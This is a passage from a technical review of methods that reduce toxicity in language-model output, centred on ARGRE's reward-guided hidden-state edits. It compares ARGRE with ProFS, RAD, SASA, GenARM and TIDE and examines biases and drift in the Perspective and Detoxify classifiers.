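Lee and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for toxicity. Their linear classifier, which takes as input GPT-2 Medium's hidden states averaged over a comment, was right on 94% of the held-out comments. By itself, this is less impressive than it sounds, because if only 8% of the comments were toxic, as in Civil Comments, always predicting "non-toxic" would be right 92% of the time.

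Their second experiment is more convincing because it changes the text. They subtracted a multiple of the classifier's vector from GPT-2's last-layer hidden state during generation, on the 1,199 challenging prompts of RealToxicityPrompts. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.6. DPO, trained on the pairs that ARGRE later used, reached 0.208 at about the same perplexity. Subtracting a single vector achieved about 85% of the reduction that DPO achieved by retraining the model. The vector by which DPO shifted the hidden states was also similar across prompts. *REPO*, the conference version of Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' paper, reports that linear classifiers can still find harmful directions after DPO and similar training.

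The evidence for exactly one direction is much weaker. Uppaal and colleagues estimated how many directions stand out from the noise at each layer, and most often got two or three. In their experiments, ProFS removes two directions from GPT-2 and ten from each larger model. The strongest direction they found in GPT-2 corresponds mainly to obscenities, and the next to milder words such as "damn" and "stupid". Lee and colleagues found separate vectors in GPT-2 for accusations such as "delusional" and "arrogant", for moral condemnation such as "shameful" and "coward", and for sexual terms.

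Later work supports this. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders and found several directions related to toxicity. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that removing individual toxic vectors from a model is not enough, because combinations of non-toxic vectors can reconstruct the toxic ones. They propose removing a whole subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations.

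Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration follows only the first principal component, and that more diverse directions might better capture the subtleties of toxicity. The pairs probably make one direction look more adequate than it is. PPLM generated the toxic texts by following a linear classifier inside GPT-2, so they are likely to contain the kind of toxicity that a single direction can capture. They probably include few insults that depend on context, such as "you belong in a zoo".

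None of these experiments tests whether toxicity changes steadily along the direction. A direction can separate toxic states from non-toxic ones, and subtracting it can make text less toxic, even if most of the change happens in a small part of the range between them.

### What a token's score depends on

ARGRE's reward network takes only the current hidden state as input, but the base model computes that state from the whole prefix. The score for "pig" can therefore differ between "you are a pig" and "we roasted a pig" if the two hidden states differ in a way the network can use. The reward model is autoregressive because no later token affects the score.

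The GenARM scorer of Xu and colleagues instead processes the prefix with its own weights. Its rewards are log probabilities, so each extra token lowers a text's reward. ARGRE's scores can be positive or negative, so an extra token can also raise the reward, and a token's score doesn't constrain the scores of its alternatives.

This freedom creates the same ambiguity that Rashid and colleagues found in ARGS. If a toxic reply consists of "you" and an insult, the network could penalise the insult alone or spread the same total penalty over both words, and only the second would steer the base model away from "you". The artificial states don't remove this ambiguity, because the loss also compares only their totals.

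As with ARGS, one network scores every text, so the scores are probably less arbitrary than the loss allows. It would also be hard for the network to put the whole reward on the last token, because the texts often stop mid-sentence and nothing in the hidden state shows which token is last.

Unlike the losses of Controlled Decoding and Re-Control, ARGRE's loss does not train the network to predict how the text will turn out. In the running example, where "you" leads to a toxic reply nine times out of ten, the network could give "you" a low score, because the hidden state after "you" probably contains some sign that an insult is likely, and such states are common in toxic texts. But it could equally penalise only the insult. A low score after "you" would be a by-product of training, and its size might not match the prefix value.

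Xiao and colleagues' main experiments evaluate the reward model only through the text it helps to generate. They do not include the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, which Khanov and colleagues reported for ARGS. This measurement would help to show what the reward model has learned. The most informative baseline would be the distance along d, summed over the tokens of each text. If the network ranked unseen pairs no better than this sum, its 4.2 million weights would add little to the direction that PCA had already supplied.

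## Steering with the reward model: ARGRE's edits and results

Before each new token, ARGRE's reward network scores the base model's hidden state. ARGRE then shifts the state along the non-toxic direction d and, from there, takes five small steps up the gradient of the reward. The base model computes its next-token probabilities from the edited state.

### Two edits per token

The first edit compares the current state with typical harmless text. Let r̄ be the average token score over the non-toxic training texts. If the current hidden state h has a score r(h) below r̄, ARGRE applies

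h ← h + (1/β) · ( r̄ − r(h) ) · d.

If the score is at or above r̄, this edit leaves the state unchanged. Otherwise, because the vector d has length 1, the state moves by the shortfall divided by β. Xiao and colleagues set β to 1. If the average r̄ is 2, a state that scores −1 moves 3 units, and a state that scores 1.5 moves half a unit.

PCA does not determine the sign of d, so a developer also has to choose it, for instance by checking which way the non-toxic texts lie along d. With the wrong sign, the edit would make the text more toxic.

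The formula uses the reward gap directly as a distance. If the reward rises by 1 per unit along d, the edit brings the state's reward to the average. If it rises by 0.5 per unit, the edit closes only half the gap, and if it rises by 3, the edit overshoots. Dividing the gap by the slope would correct for this, but ARGRE doesn't. The training constant βr therefore also affects the guidance strength, as it does in GenARM. Halving βr would roughly double the rewards needed to fit the same labels, which would roughly double the length of the edit.

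The first edit also applies to many harmless states. Because r̄ is an average over harmless tokens, about half of them would fall below it if their scores were spread evenly around it. Most of these shifts are probably small.

The second edit repeats the following step five times, with a step size η of 0.5:

h ← h + η · ∇r(h).

Re-Control uses the same kind of update but takes 200 steps per token in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. They argue that ARGRE's initial shift makes a few steps sufficient and reduces the risk of getting stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves the state even though better states exist elsewhere.

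### The first edit is a form of guided decoding

Xiao and colleagues' diagram of ARGRE places both edits after the last transformer layer and before the linear output layer. As with Re-Control, an edit there is equivalent to guided decoding. If the first edit moves the state by a distance g, it multiplies the probability of each token v by

exp( g · (w_v · d) )

before rescaling, where w_v is the token's vector in the output layer. The number w_v · d does not depend on the text, so a program could compute it once for every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the first edit adds this fixed pattern, multiplied by g, to the scores that the output layer gives the tokens.

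Suppose the text so far is "you people are", and the base model gives "idiots" a probability of 0.3 and "wrong" 0.2. If w_v · d is −0.5 for "idiots" and 0.1 for "wrong", a shift of half a unit leaves "wrong" slightly less likely than "idiots", while a shift of 3 units makes it four times as likely as "idiots".

LLaMA and many other models normalise the final state before the output layer. If the edit comes before that step, the pattern is still fixed, but its strength also depends on the length of the state, and the edit slightly rescales the base model's own scores.

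Changing the final state affects later text only through the sampled token, because the transformer otherwise carries forward only what its layers computed before the change. ARGRE's edits therefore amount to altering token probabilities directly, which Xiao and colleagues warn can harm fluency under strong control. Any advantage in fluency must come from how ARGRE alters those probabilities, not from its use of hidden states.

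Troshin and colleagues describe a reward table with a row for each prefix and a column for each next token. ARGRE's first edit makes every row a multiple of a single row, so the table has rank 1, compared with up to 768 for RAD-Q. If that single row penalises "pig", the edit penalises it after "we roasted a" as well as after "you are a". The prefix's score can change only the size of the penalty.

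It is less clear which words the pattern favours. Uppaal and colleagues used the same product, w_v · d, to link GPT-2's strongest toxic direction to obscenities, but they looked at a middle layer. Duan and colleagues did a similar analysis of Qwen3-0.6B and found toxic words in the middle layers but not in the highest ones. At the last layer, the leading direction pointed to words such as "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". They analysed the output of one part of each layer rather than the full hidden state, so the result may not apply to ARGRE. But a direction from the final layer might still partly separate encyclopedic writing from casual writing. This is more likely because the non-toxic texts in ARGRE's pairs continue Wikipedia sentences.

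In the running example, a pattern that mainly penalises obscene words would treat "you" and "they" almost alike, so the chance of each as the first word would stay near 50% however low the prompt scored. After "you", a low score could trigger a strong shift against insults. The first edit can therefore steer harder against a likely insult, but it can do little to prevent the opening that makes the insult likely.

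The gradient steps also add a vector before the output layer, so they too amount to guided decoding, but their pattern can vary by context because the gradient changes with the hidden state. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the 1,024 weight vectors in the reward network's first layer, so the two edits together can produce a table of rank up to 1,025.

Other methods vary the direction itself. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single global direction is too coarse because toxic language differs between contexts. For each input, their method finds the most similar training examples, averages the differences between their toxic and non-toxic versions, and blends the result with the global average. It applies the shift to selected attention heads, so later layers can still respond to it.

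### What Xiao and colleagues compared

Xiao and colleagues tested ARGRE on eight models, from GPT-2 Medium with 355 million parameters to LLaMA-30B. The other six were OPT 6.7B, Mistral 7B, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B, and supervised fine-tuned (SFT) versions of Mistral 7B and LLaMA-7B. Every method used 2,000 training pairs. The models continued the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the open-source classifier Detoxify scored the continuations. Results are averaged over three runs with different random samples.

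The evaluation follows Uppaal and colleagues, whose method ProFS is one of the rivals. ProFS edits the base model's weights once, before generation. At each of the higher layers, it takes the differences between toxic and non-toxic hidden states and removes the part that lies along the average non-toxic state. A singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, then finds the k strongest directions v₁ to v_k in what remains. Finally, ProFS multiplies one of the layer's weight matrices, W, by a projection:

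W ← (I − P) · W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ.

After this, the matrix can no longer add anything to the hidden state along those directions. In Uppaal and colleagues' own tests, this method lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8% with 500 pairs, while DPO lowered it to about 36% with 2,000 pairs.

The other baselines are Re-Control, GenARM and, on LLaMA-7B only, DPO. Xiao and colleagues searched for the best inference settings for Re-Control and GenARM but used the suggested defaults for ProFS. That may have put ProFS at a disadvantage on the LLaMA models, which Uppaal and colleagues had not tested. Uppaal and colleagues chose the number of directions by cross-validation and warn that a poor choice can drastically damage a model's abilities.

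Re-Control and GenARM also had much less data than in their original experiments. The comparison therefore shows which method does best with 2,000 pairs, and the ranking could change with more.

### Lower toxicity on all eight models

The table shows average toxicity as a percentage, so lower is better.

| Base model | No guidance | ProFS | Re-Control | GenARM | ARGRE, first edit only | ARGRE, both edits |
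|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 36.9 | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 45.5 | 43.0 | 35.5 | 21.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.8 | 30.1 | 33.4 | 21.5 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 34.8 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 14.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 43.3 | 28.1 | 32.5 | 23.9 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, SFT | 46.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 41.6 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 22.3 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
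| LLaMA-30B | 41.7 | 31.9 | 31.3 | 23.8 | 18.5 | 17.7 |

ARGRE has the lowest toxicity on every model. Its toxicity is 3 to 10 points lower than GenARM's on the Mistral and LLaMA models, and the gap is larger on the other two. DPO reduced toxicity the least on LLaMA-7B, to 34.3%.

Xiao and colleagues report a 62.21% reduction in toxicity in their abstract and "up to" 62.21% in their introduction. The table shows that this is the mean over the eight models, not the maximum. OPT 6.7B raises the mean with a reduction of 87%, while the other seven average about 59%. By the same calculation, the mean reduction is 43% for GenARM, 28% for ProFS and 26% for Re-Control.

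The result on OPT may reflect stronger rather than better steering. The perplexity of OPT's text nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 17.0, the largest increase ARGRE caused on any model. ARGRE measures its shifts in the units of each model's hidden states, so the same β can steer one model much harder than another.

The next table averages the other measures over the models. The original model computes the perplexity of the generated text, and the guided model computes the perplexity of Wikipedia text. Accuracy covers seven multiple-choice benchmarks and excludes GPT-2 Medium, which Xiao and colleagues did not test on them.

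| Measure | No guidance | ProFS | Re-Control | GenARM | ARGRE, first edit only | ARGRE, both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of generated text | 7.3 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 10.7 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Accuracy | 60.9% | 58.2% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Seconds for 128 tokens, LLaMA-30B | 8.14 | 8.18 | 58.69 | 18.94 | 8.20 | 9.30 |

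Steering harder usually lowers toxicity but makes text less fluent, so results at a single strength are hard to compare. The comparison with GenARM and Re-Control is still clear because ARGRE's text has lower toxicity and lower perplexity than theirs on all eight models, though its perplexity is almost the same as GenARM's on the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. ProFS ties with ARGRE on average perplexity and is clearly more fluent on some models, including OPT, whose text it barely changes.

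ARGRE still noticeably affects fluency, raising the perplexity of generated text by more than 75%. Its effect on accuracy is negligible, while ProFS lowers accuracy by 2.7 points. Xiao and colleagues report a drop of 2.4 points for ProFS, apparently because they divided the total over seven models by eight.

The comparison omits RAD, SASA and DExperts, three methods designed or tested specifically for reducing toxicity. ARGRE does not have the lowest toxicity of any known method on GPT-2 Medium. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiments on that model, DExperts reached 13.9%, compared with ARGRE's 18.5% on the same kind of test. But they rated DExperts poorly on fluency, speed and need for data, so ARGRE may well offer the better compromise.

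### Where the time saving comes from

Xiao and colleagues also report that ARGRE reduces inference time by 47.58%. The times in their table imply a slightly larger reduction relative to GenARM, from 18.94 seconds to 9.30, or 51%. With only the first edit, the reduction is 57%.

GenARM's running time depends heavily on the size of its scorer. Xiao and colleagues built the scorer by adding small trainable matrices to each layer of the base model, so a 30-billion-parameter scorer had to run alongside a base model of the same size. But Xu and colleagues designed GenARM so that a small scorer could guide a larger model. If running time grows with the number of parameters, a seven-billion-parameter scorer would cut GenARM's time to about 10 seconds, close to ARGRE's, but it might not reduce toxicity as much as the larger scorer.

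ARGRE is faster than Re-Control almost entirely because it takes fewer gradient steps. Re-Control takes 200 steps for each of 128 tokens, which adds 50.55 seconds to unguided generation, or about 2 milliseconds per step. ARGRE takes five steps per token, which adds 1.10 seconds, or about 1.7 milliseconds per step. Re-Control might not always need 200 steps, though. *Pref-CTRL* found that 100 steps gave the highest reward for its own modified version of Re-Control on one preference dataset.

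### Stereotypes and jailbreaks

Xiao and colleagues tried ARGRE on two further tasks with Mistral 7B. In the first, the model classified 654 sentences as stereotypes, anti-stereotypes or unrelated to stereotypes. The researchers trained each method on half the sentences and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The second task used 700 jailbreak prompts, written to trick the model into producing harmful content. The training data for this task were 128 pairs of benign and harmful texts.

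| Task | No guidance | ProFS | Re-Control | GenARM | ARGRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes classified correctly | 48.1% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 53.5% | 54.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts refused | 45.1% | 67.7% | 64.9% | 68.4% | 73.0% |

With 654 sentences, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so ARGRE's lead of 1.2 points over GenARM may be chance. Its lead on jailbreaks is stronger evidence, but not decisive. Excessive caution also raises the refusal rate, since a model that refused every request would score 100%. A matching test on harmless requests would show whether the extra refusals are limited to harmful requests.

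### How much each part contributes

On LLaMA-7B, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of training pairs. Without guidance, the model's toxicity is 43.27%.

| Training pairs | DPO | Re-Control | ProFS | GenARM | ARGRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.81 | 36.21 | 29.87 | 30.10 | 22.19 |
| 500 | 39.67 | 35.86 | 29.13 | 27.30 | 21.40 |
| 1,000 | 35.97 | 34.79 | 28.45 | 26.45 | 20.01 |
| 1,500 | 35.06 | 33.17 | 28.16 | 26.99 | 18.42 |
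| 2,000 | 34.30 | 32.52 | 28.07 | 23.86 | 18.06 |

With 100 pairs, ARGRE achieves 84% of the toxicity reduction it does with 2,000, and its text is less toxic than GenARM's with 2,000. This is the best evidence for its data efficiency. ProFS also changes little between 100 and 2,000 pairs, which fits the theory that finding a direction takes few examples. DPO and GenARM, which train far more parameters, gain more from extra data and may not have levelled off at 2,000. Training them on Lee and colleagues' full set of pairs would have tested whether they had.

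A second ablation varied the number of artificial states between the two texts of a pair. With none, toxicity was 26.64%, worse than GenARM's 23.86%. One artificial state lowered it to 22.65% and seven to 18.06%. With 9 to 15, it stayed within about a quarter of a percentage point of 18.06%.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to denser supervision, but the experiment also changes the amount of training and probably the strength of the steering. Over three passes, a reward network trained on 16,000 comparisons processes eight times as many as one trained on the original 2,000 pairs. Each artificial state also adds a comparison that pushes rewards apart along d, which probably widens the total reward gap between toxic and non-toxic states. ARGRE uses a reward gap as the length of its first edit, so a wider gap at the same β makes the steering stronger.

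Some of the 8.58-point improvement could therefore come from longer training or a higher guidance strength. The ablation results include toxicity but not perplexity, which would have helped show whether the steering was simply stronger. A fairer test would train both networks for the same number of steps and compare them across a range of β.

Nearly all of ARGRE's measured reduction in toxicity comes from the first edit, which adds a fixed pattern to the token scores. On LLaMA-7B, this edit lowers toxicity to 19.49% without any gradient steps, which is 94% of the full reduction. Perplexity is 11.60, compared with 12.36 when both edits are used. On average across all eight models, the first edit alone reduces toxicity by 59.6%, and both edits together reduce it by 62.2%.

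That makes a constant shift along d an obvious baseline. It would apply the same shift to every token and need no reward network. It could be hard to beat, since Lee and colleagues used such a shift to cut GPT-2 Medium's average Perspective score by 46%. On the same model, ARGRE's first edit cut the Detoxify score by 59%. The classifiers and vectors differ, so the 13-point difference does not measure the benefit of varying the strength. Xiao and colleagues' three main ablations do not include a constant shift.

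### Is the guidance stable?

Xiao and colleagues describe ARGRE's guidance as stable and precise. Stability could mean that retraining on a different sample of pairs gives similar results. The standard deviation across the three runs averages about 1.2 points for ARGRE, 1.1 for GenARM, 1.2 for ProFS and 1.4 for Re-Control. The unguided scores do not vary between runs, so the spread probably comes from training. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but they show no sign that ARGRE is less sensitive to its training sample than GenARM.

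ARGRE is more consistent across base models than GenARM and ProFS. On base models other than OPT, ARGRE reduces toxicity by 57% to 62%, GenARM by 23% to 50%, and ProFS by 23% to 49%. On OPT, ProFS reduces it by only 5%. Consistency would matter to a developer who wants to use a method on a new model without much tuning.

The results also depend little on the step size of the second edit:

| Step size η | Toxicity | Perplexity |
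|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.49 | 11.60 |
| 0.1 | 19.15 | 11.76 |
| 0.25 | 18.48 | 12.21 |
| 0.5 | 18.06 | 12.36 |
| 0.75 | 17.57 | 12.50 |
| 1.0 | 17.58 | 12.66 |

This supports the claim of stability and contrasts with ARGS, whose text turned into gibberish when the strength was too high for the task. But η controls the edit that contributes least. The main ablations do not vary β, which controls the first edit and is ARGRE's most important setting, so they don't show how well ARGRE works when β is poorly chosen.

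### Is the guidance precise?

With ARGRE, accuracy is unchanged and perplexity on Wikipedia text rises only slightly. These results support the idea that its guidance is precise, changing toxic text and leaving other text alone. Xiao and colleagues say this is because ARGRE mainly adjusts toxic representations.

Wikipedia is an easy case, however, because r̄ is the average score for continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Ordinary Wikipedia text should therefore need only small shifts. Friendly slang, fiction with angry characters or a news report about a hate crime would be harder. If d partly separates formal from casual writing, ARGRE might alter such text even when it is harmless. A direct test would measure how often the first edit applies to harmless text in various styles, and how far it moves the state.

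One of Xiao and colleagues' examples shows that removing abusive words does not necessarily remove hostility. The prompt quotes threatening messages and breaks off after "Go back to". Unguided LLaMA-7B continues with "your country" and an obscene insult. With only ARGRE's first edit, the model continues with "the Middle East and the United". The obscenity is gone, but telling someone to go back to the Middle East is still hostile.

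Xiao and colleagues also base their claim of precision on a contrast with sequence-level reward models. They say these models assign the reward only at the last token and so give imprecise signals during generation, whereas ARGRE scores every token. The most direct test would replace ARGRE's reward network with one trained only on the last token's state, keeping the direction, the artificial states and both edits the same. The main text doesn't include this ablation, and the comparison with GenARM can't replace it because GenARM also scores every token.

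ARGRE's lead over Re-Control also doesn't isolate the effect of scoring tokens. Re-Control predicts a final reward from each hidden state, while ARGRE learns from comparisons between texts, and they also edit differently. *Pref-CTRL* kept Re-Control's edits but added a loss that compares the final states of preferred and rejected responses, along with a term to prevent over-optimisation. On Vicuna-7B with the SHP data, the win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.5% according to one Llama-based judge, but only from 53.5% to 53.7% according to GPT-5.1. Learning from comparisons may help, but it probably explains only part of ARGRE's lead.

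### No independent rerun so far

No other group appears to have published a rerun of ARGRE, so all these results come from its developers. In later work, Duan and colleagues tested two of its rivals, ProFS and DPO, on six models and also found that ProFS lowered toxicity more than DPO with fewer training pairs. Their own method, GLOSS, pools the toxic directions from all layers before removing them from the weights, and it did better than both.

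Saglam and Kalogerias reran RAD, SASA and other baselines on four models. They rescored all the outputs because Perspective API changes over time. Their comparison does not include ARGRE. Adding it would compare it with methods trained on two million comments, under the same prompts, sampling settings and classifier.

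## What a lower toxicity score shows

Almost all the evidence that RAD, SASA and ARGRE reduce toxicity comes from automatic classifiers (Perspective API for RAD and SASA, Detoxify for ARGRE). A method can lower these scores without making text less offensive to people. Its reward model may make the same mistakes as the classifier, or the method may steer the language model so strongly that the text stops making sense. Scores from different years may also come from different versions of the classifier, so they may not be comparable.

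### From a score to a toxic rate

Most papers call a text toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias describe the score as the probability that the text is toxic, and cite a finding by Gehman and colleagues that labels based on the 0.5 threshold match those of human raters 88% of the time. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half the texts were toxic.

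A text with a given score is less likely to be toxic when toxic texts are rarer. If the scores are accurate on the balanced data, a score of 0.9 is nine times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. If 8% of texts are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the probability that a text with this score is toxic is 9 · 0.08 / (9 · 0.08 + 0.92), or about 44%.

A fixed threshold also hides continuations that score just below it. Troshin and colleagues print continuations of a prompt that quotes an attacker's text message and breaks off after "If I". In the most toxic of RAD-Q's 25 continuations at β = 100, the attacker plans to get in a car and "drive over a curb". This continuation scores 0.47, so the prompt counts as having no toxic continuations.

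The number of samples matters too. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 22% with 25 samples per prompt and 3% with three.

Detoxify is open source, so anyone can keep a fixed copy, but it isn't independent of Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its developers trained it on data from three competitions run by Jigsaw, which makes Perspective. The developers warn in the documentation that Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

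### When the reward model and the classifier share mistakes

Researchers have documented many of Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues report that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Later studies found that Perspective too often flags African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found a similar bias against African-American English in academic classifiers.

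Perspective also misses abuse, especially hate speech that readers need background knowledge to recognise. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so outsiders can measure these biases but can't trace their causes.

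A reward model that shares the biases of the classifier used to evaluate it will look better than it is. Suppose a base model writes 100 continuations, including ten insults and five harmless mentions of gay people, and the classifier scores all 15 as toxic. Guidance from the reward model removes five of the insults and all five harmless mentions. The classifier's count drops by two-thirds, from 15 to five, although only half the insults are gone and losing the harmless mentions makes the output worse.

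RAD and ARGRE are both exposed to this problem. RAD's training labels follow Perspective's rating guidelines, and ARGRE's training pairs and Detoxify both depend on Jigsaw comments. Quark and PPO are even more exposed because they retrain the base model on Perspective's own scores.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers and to filter training data in 29. Filtering can remove harmless text in a minority dialect before training, and evaluating the model later with the same classifier won't reveal the loss. The studies they cite show that these biases exist, but not how much the biases contribute to RAD's or ARGRE's measured improvement.

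### Does a second classifier agree?

Shared mistakes arguably matter less if methods keep their ranking under another classifier. Troshin and colleagues rescored their texts with an open-source classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions, and reported the same relative results as with Perspective. Toxicity still fell steadily as β rose, and distilled RAD-Q performed about as well as RAD-V, the original design.

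The two measures agree well but not completely. At β = 200, RAD-Q trained on labels alone has a slightly lower average worst toxicity than RAD-V and the distilled version when scored by Perspective. When scored by the RoBERTa classifier, it has the highest of the three, at 0.056, compared with 0.039 for RAD-V and 0.038 for the distilled version. The Perspective scores were so close that this change of order is not surprising.

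The absolute numbers differ much more between the two classifiers. For RAD-V at β = 50, 1.4% of prompts have a toxic continuation according to Perspective and 9.7% according to the RoBERTa classifier. At β = 100, the figures are 0.5% and 5.2%. It is therefore safer to claim that one method beats another than that a method has nearly eliminated toxicity.

Even a stable ranking leaves some doubt, because all three reward models were trained on the same comments. If they all suppress harmless mentions of minorities, their ranking could stay the same under any classifier.

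### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users a way to keep an older version. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), who rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. A new method could therefore seem to beat an old one just because it was tested later.

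Deng and Raffel avoided most of this problem by rescoring the outputs of nearly all their baselines in May and June 2023. For PPO and Quark, they kept the older published figures. Rescoring would not have been enough for these two methods, because training against a newer version of Perspective would have produced different models.

The drift seems to have been uneven. Troshin and colleagues reevaluated RAD in June and July 2024 and found almost the same values as Deng and Raffel. At β = 50, the average worst toxicity was 0.184, compared with 0.183 originally, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 1.4% both times. Some papers' scores may therefore be comparable despite the large changes that Pozzobon and colleagues found, but readers can't tell which ones without rescoring the continuations.

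That check will be impossible once Jigsaw closes Perspective at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct migration support. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Researchers can use these scores to check how closely a new classifier matches Perspective, but they won't cover text generated with ARGRE after the closure.

Another hosted service could have the same problem. OpenAI, for example, may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model's name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers.

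### RAD and SASA on newer models

Most guided-decoding results come from language models released between 2019 and 2023. Saglam and Kalogerias tested RAD and SASA on GPT-2 Large and three newer models. For each prompt, they generated three 20-token completions at a temperature of 0.1, at which the base model almost always produces its most likely token. They measured perplexity with a larger model from the same family.

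They also introduced their own method, TIDE, which changes the prompt instead of the next-token probabilities. A language model first converts each prompt token into a vector called an embedding. TIDE adds small random changes to these vectors, generates a completion from each altered prompt, and has Perspective score the completions. With X for the embeddings, Φ(X) for the toxicity of the resulting completion, Uᵢ for a random change and μ for its size, it estimates the direction in which toxicity rises as

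g = average over i of [ ( Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X) ) / μ ] · Uᵢ.

TIDE moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction, and repeats this until the score drops below 0.5 or it has taken ten steps. The changes are so small that the embeddings still decode to the original prompt. The method needs no training, but on Llama 3.1-8B it takes about nine seconds per prompt, compared with one second for RAD.

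The next table covers the 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each cell gives the average worst toxicity, then the perplexity.

| Base model | No guidance | RAD, β = 100 | SASA, β = 500 | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 / 3.54 | 0.167 / 6.07 | 0.546 / 6.42 | 0.184 / 5.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 / 4.28 | 0.129 / 7.06 | 0.281 / 5.67 | 0.144 / 4.20 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 / 3.36 | 0.149 / 5.99 | 0.283 / 11.77 | 0.151 / 4.57 |
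| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 / 4.13 | 0.134 / 7.21 | 0.557 / 4.17 | 0.156 / 5.53 |

RAD's results carry over well to the newer models, where it lowers worst toxicity by 62% to 73%, compared with 77% on GPT-2 Large. However, perplexity rises by roughly two-thirds or more on all four models. RAD also works on AttaQ, a set of 1,402 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Without guidance, 1.6% to 10.1% of these prompts drew a toxic completion. RAD at β = 100 reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.9% and raised perplexity by less than one point.

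SASA does much worse than in its original evaluation. It hardly changes toxicity on Llama and GPT-2 Large. On Gemma, it halves toxicity but more than triples perplexity. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the low temperature. A token that is 1.5 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 becomes about 58 times as likely at 0.1, and SASA's adjustments are usually too small to offset a difference that large.

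Tests at a temperature of 1, with 25 completions per prompt, support this explanation for GPT-2 Large. SASA at β = 100 lowered its worst toxicity from 0.912 to 0.448, and RAD lowered it to 0.366. But on Qwen3-4B, SASA lowered it only from 0.589 to 0.558, and RAD lowered it to 0.481. Temperature therefore can't be the full explanation, and a strength that works on one model may be too weak for another.

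TIDE often has the best balance of toxicity and perplexity, but it has an unfair advantage because Perspective both guides its search and scores the results. TIDE keeps searching until a completion passes Perspective's toxicity check. A fairer comparison would also let RAD generate new completions until one passes.

Saglam and Kalogerias partly address this by rescoring the texts with Detoxify. They compare TIDE with RAD at the strength that gives the closest perplexity. On GPT-2 Large, RAD's toxicity is 34% higher than TIDE's by Perspective but only 6% higher by Detoxify. TIDE's relative lead also shrinks on Llama and Gemma, but grows on Qwen. Some of TIDE's advantage on GPT-2 Large therefore probably comes from fitting Perspective in particular.

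All four models were tested without safety training, because models without it are more likely to produce toxic text. The results don't show how much further RAD or SASA would reduce toxicity in a chatbot that already avoids insults.

### Low scores for odd or empty text

Strong guidance has little toxicity to remove on prompts that rarely lead to toxic text. Saglam and Kalogerias also used BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts for measuring bias in generated text. The table again gives average worst toxicity, then perplexity.

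| Base model | Toxic rate without guidance | No guidance | RAD, β = 10 | RAD, β = 500 | SASA, β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.3% | 0.044 / 3.79 | 0.037 / 3.78 | 0.019 / 11.93 | 0.047 / 8.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 0.031 / 3.35 | 0.030 / 3.33 | 0.023 / 11.58 | 0.033 / 4.93 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.2% | 0.046 / 3.14 | 0.040 / 3.15 | 0.026 / 10.40 | 0.038 / 9.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.4% | 0.059 / 4.80 | 0.047 / 4.75 | 0.035 / 9.39 | 0.058 / 4.81 |

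On Llama 3.1-8B, RAD at β = 500 lowers the average worst toxicity by 57%, from 0.044 to 0.019. But only 0.3% of the prompts led to a toxic completion without RAD, and β = 10 was enough to cut this to 0.0% without raising perplexity. Increasing β from 10 to 500 mostly lowered the scores of harmless text, and it tripled perplexity.

On the other three models, raising β from 300 to 500 made the toxicity score slightly worse. SASA changed toxicity little except on Gemma, but at β = 500 it more than doubled Llama's perplexity. Even GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, produced toxic text for only 1.4% of these prompts, so the low rates are probably due more to the mild prompts and low temperature than to progress in language models.

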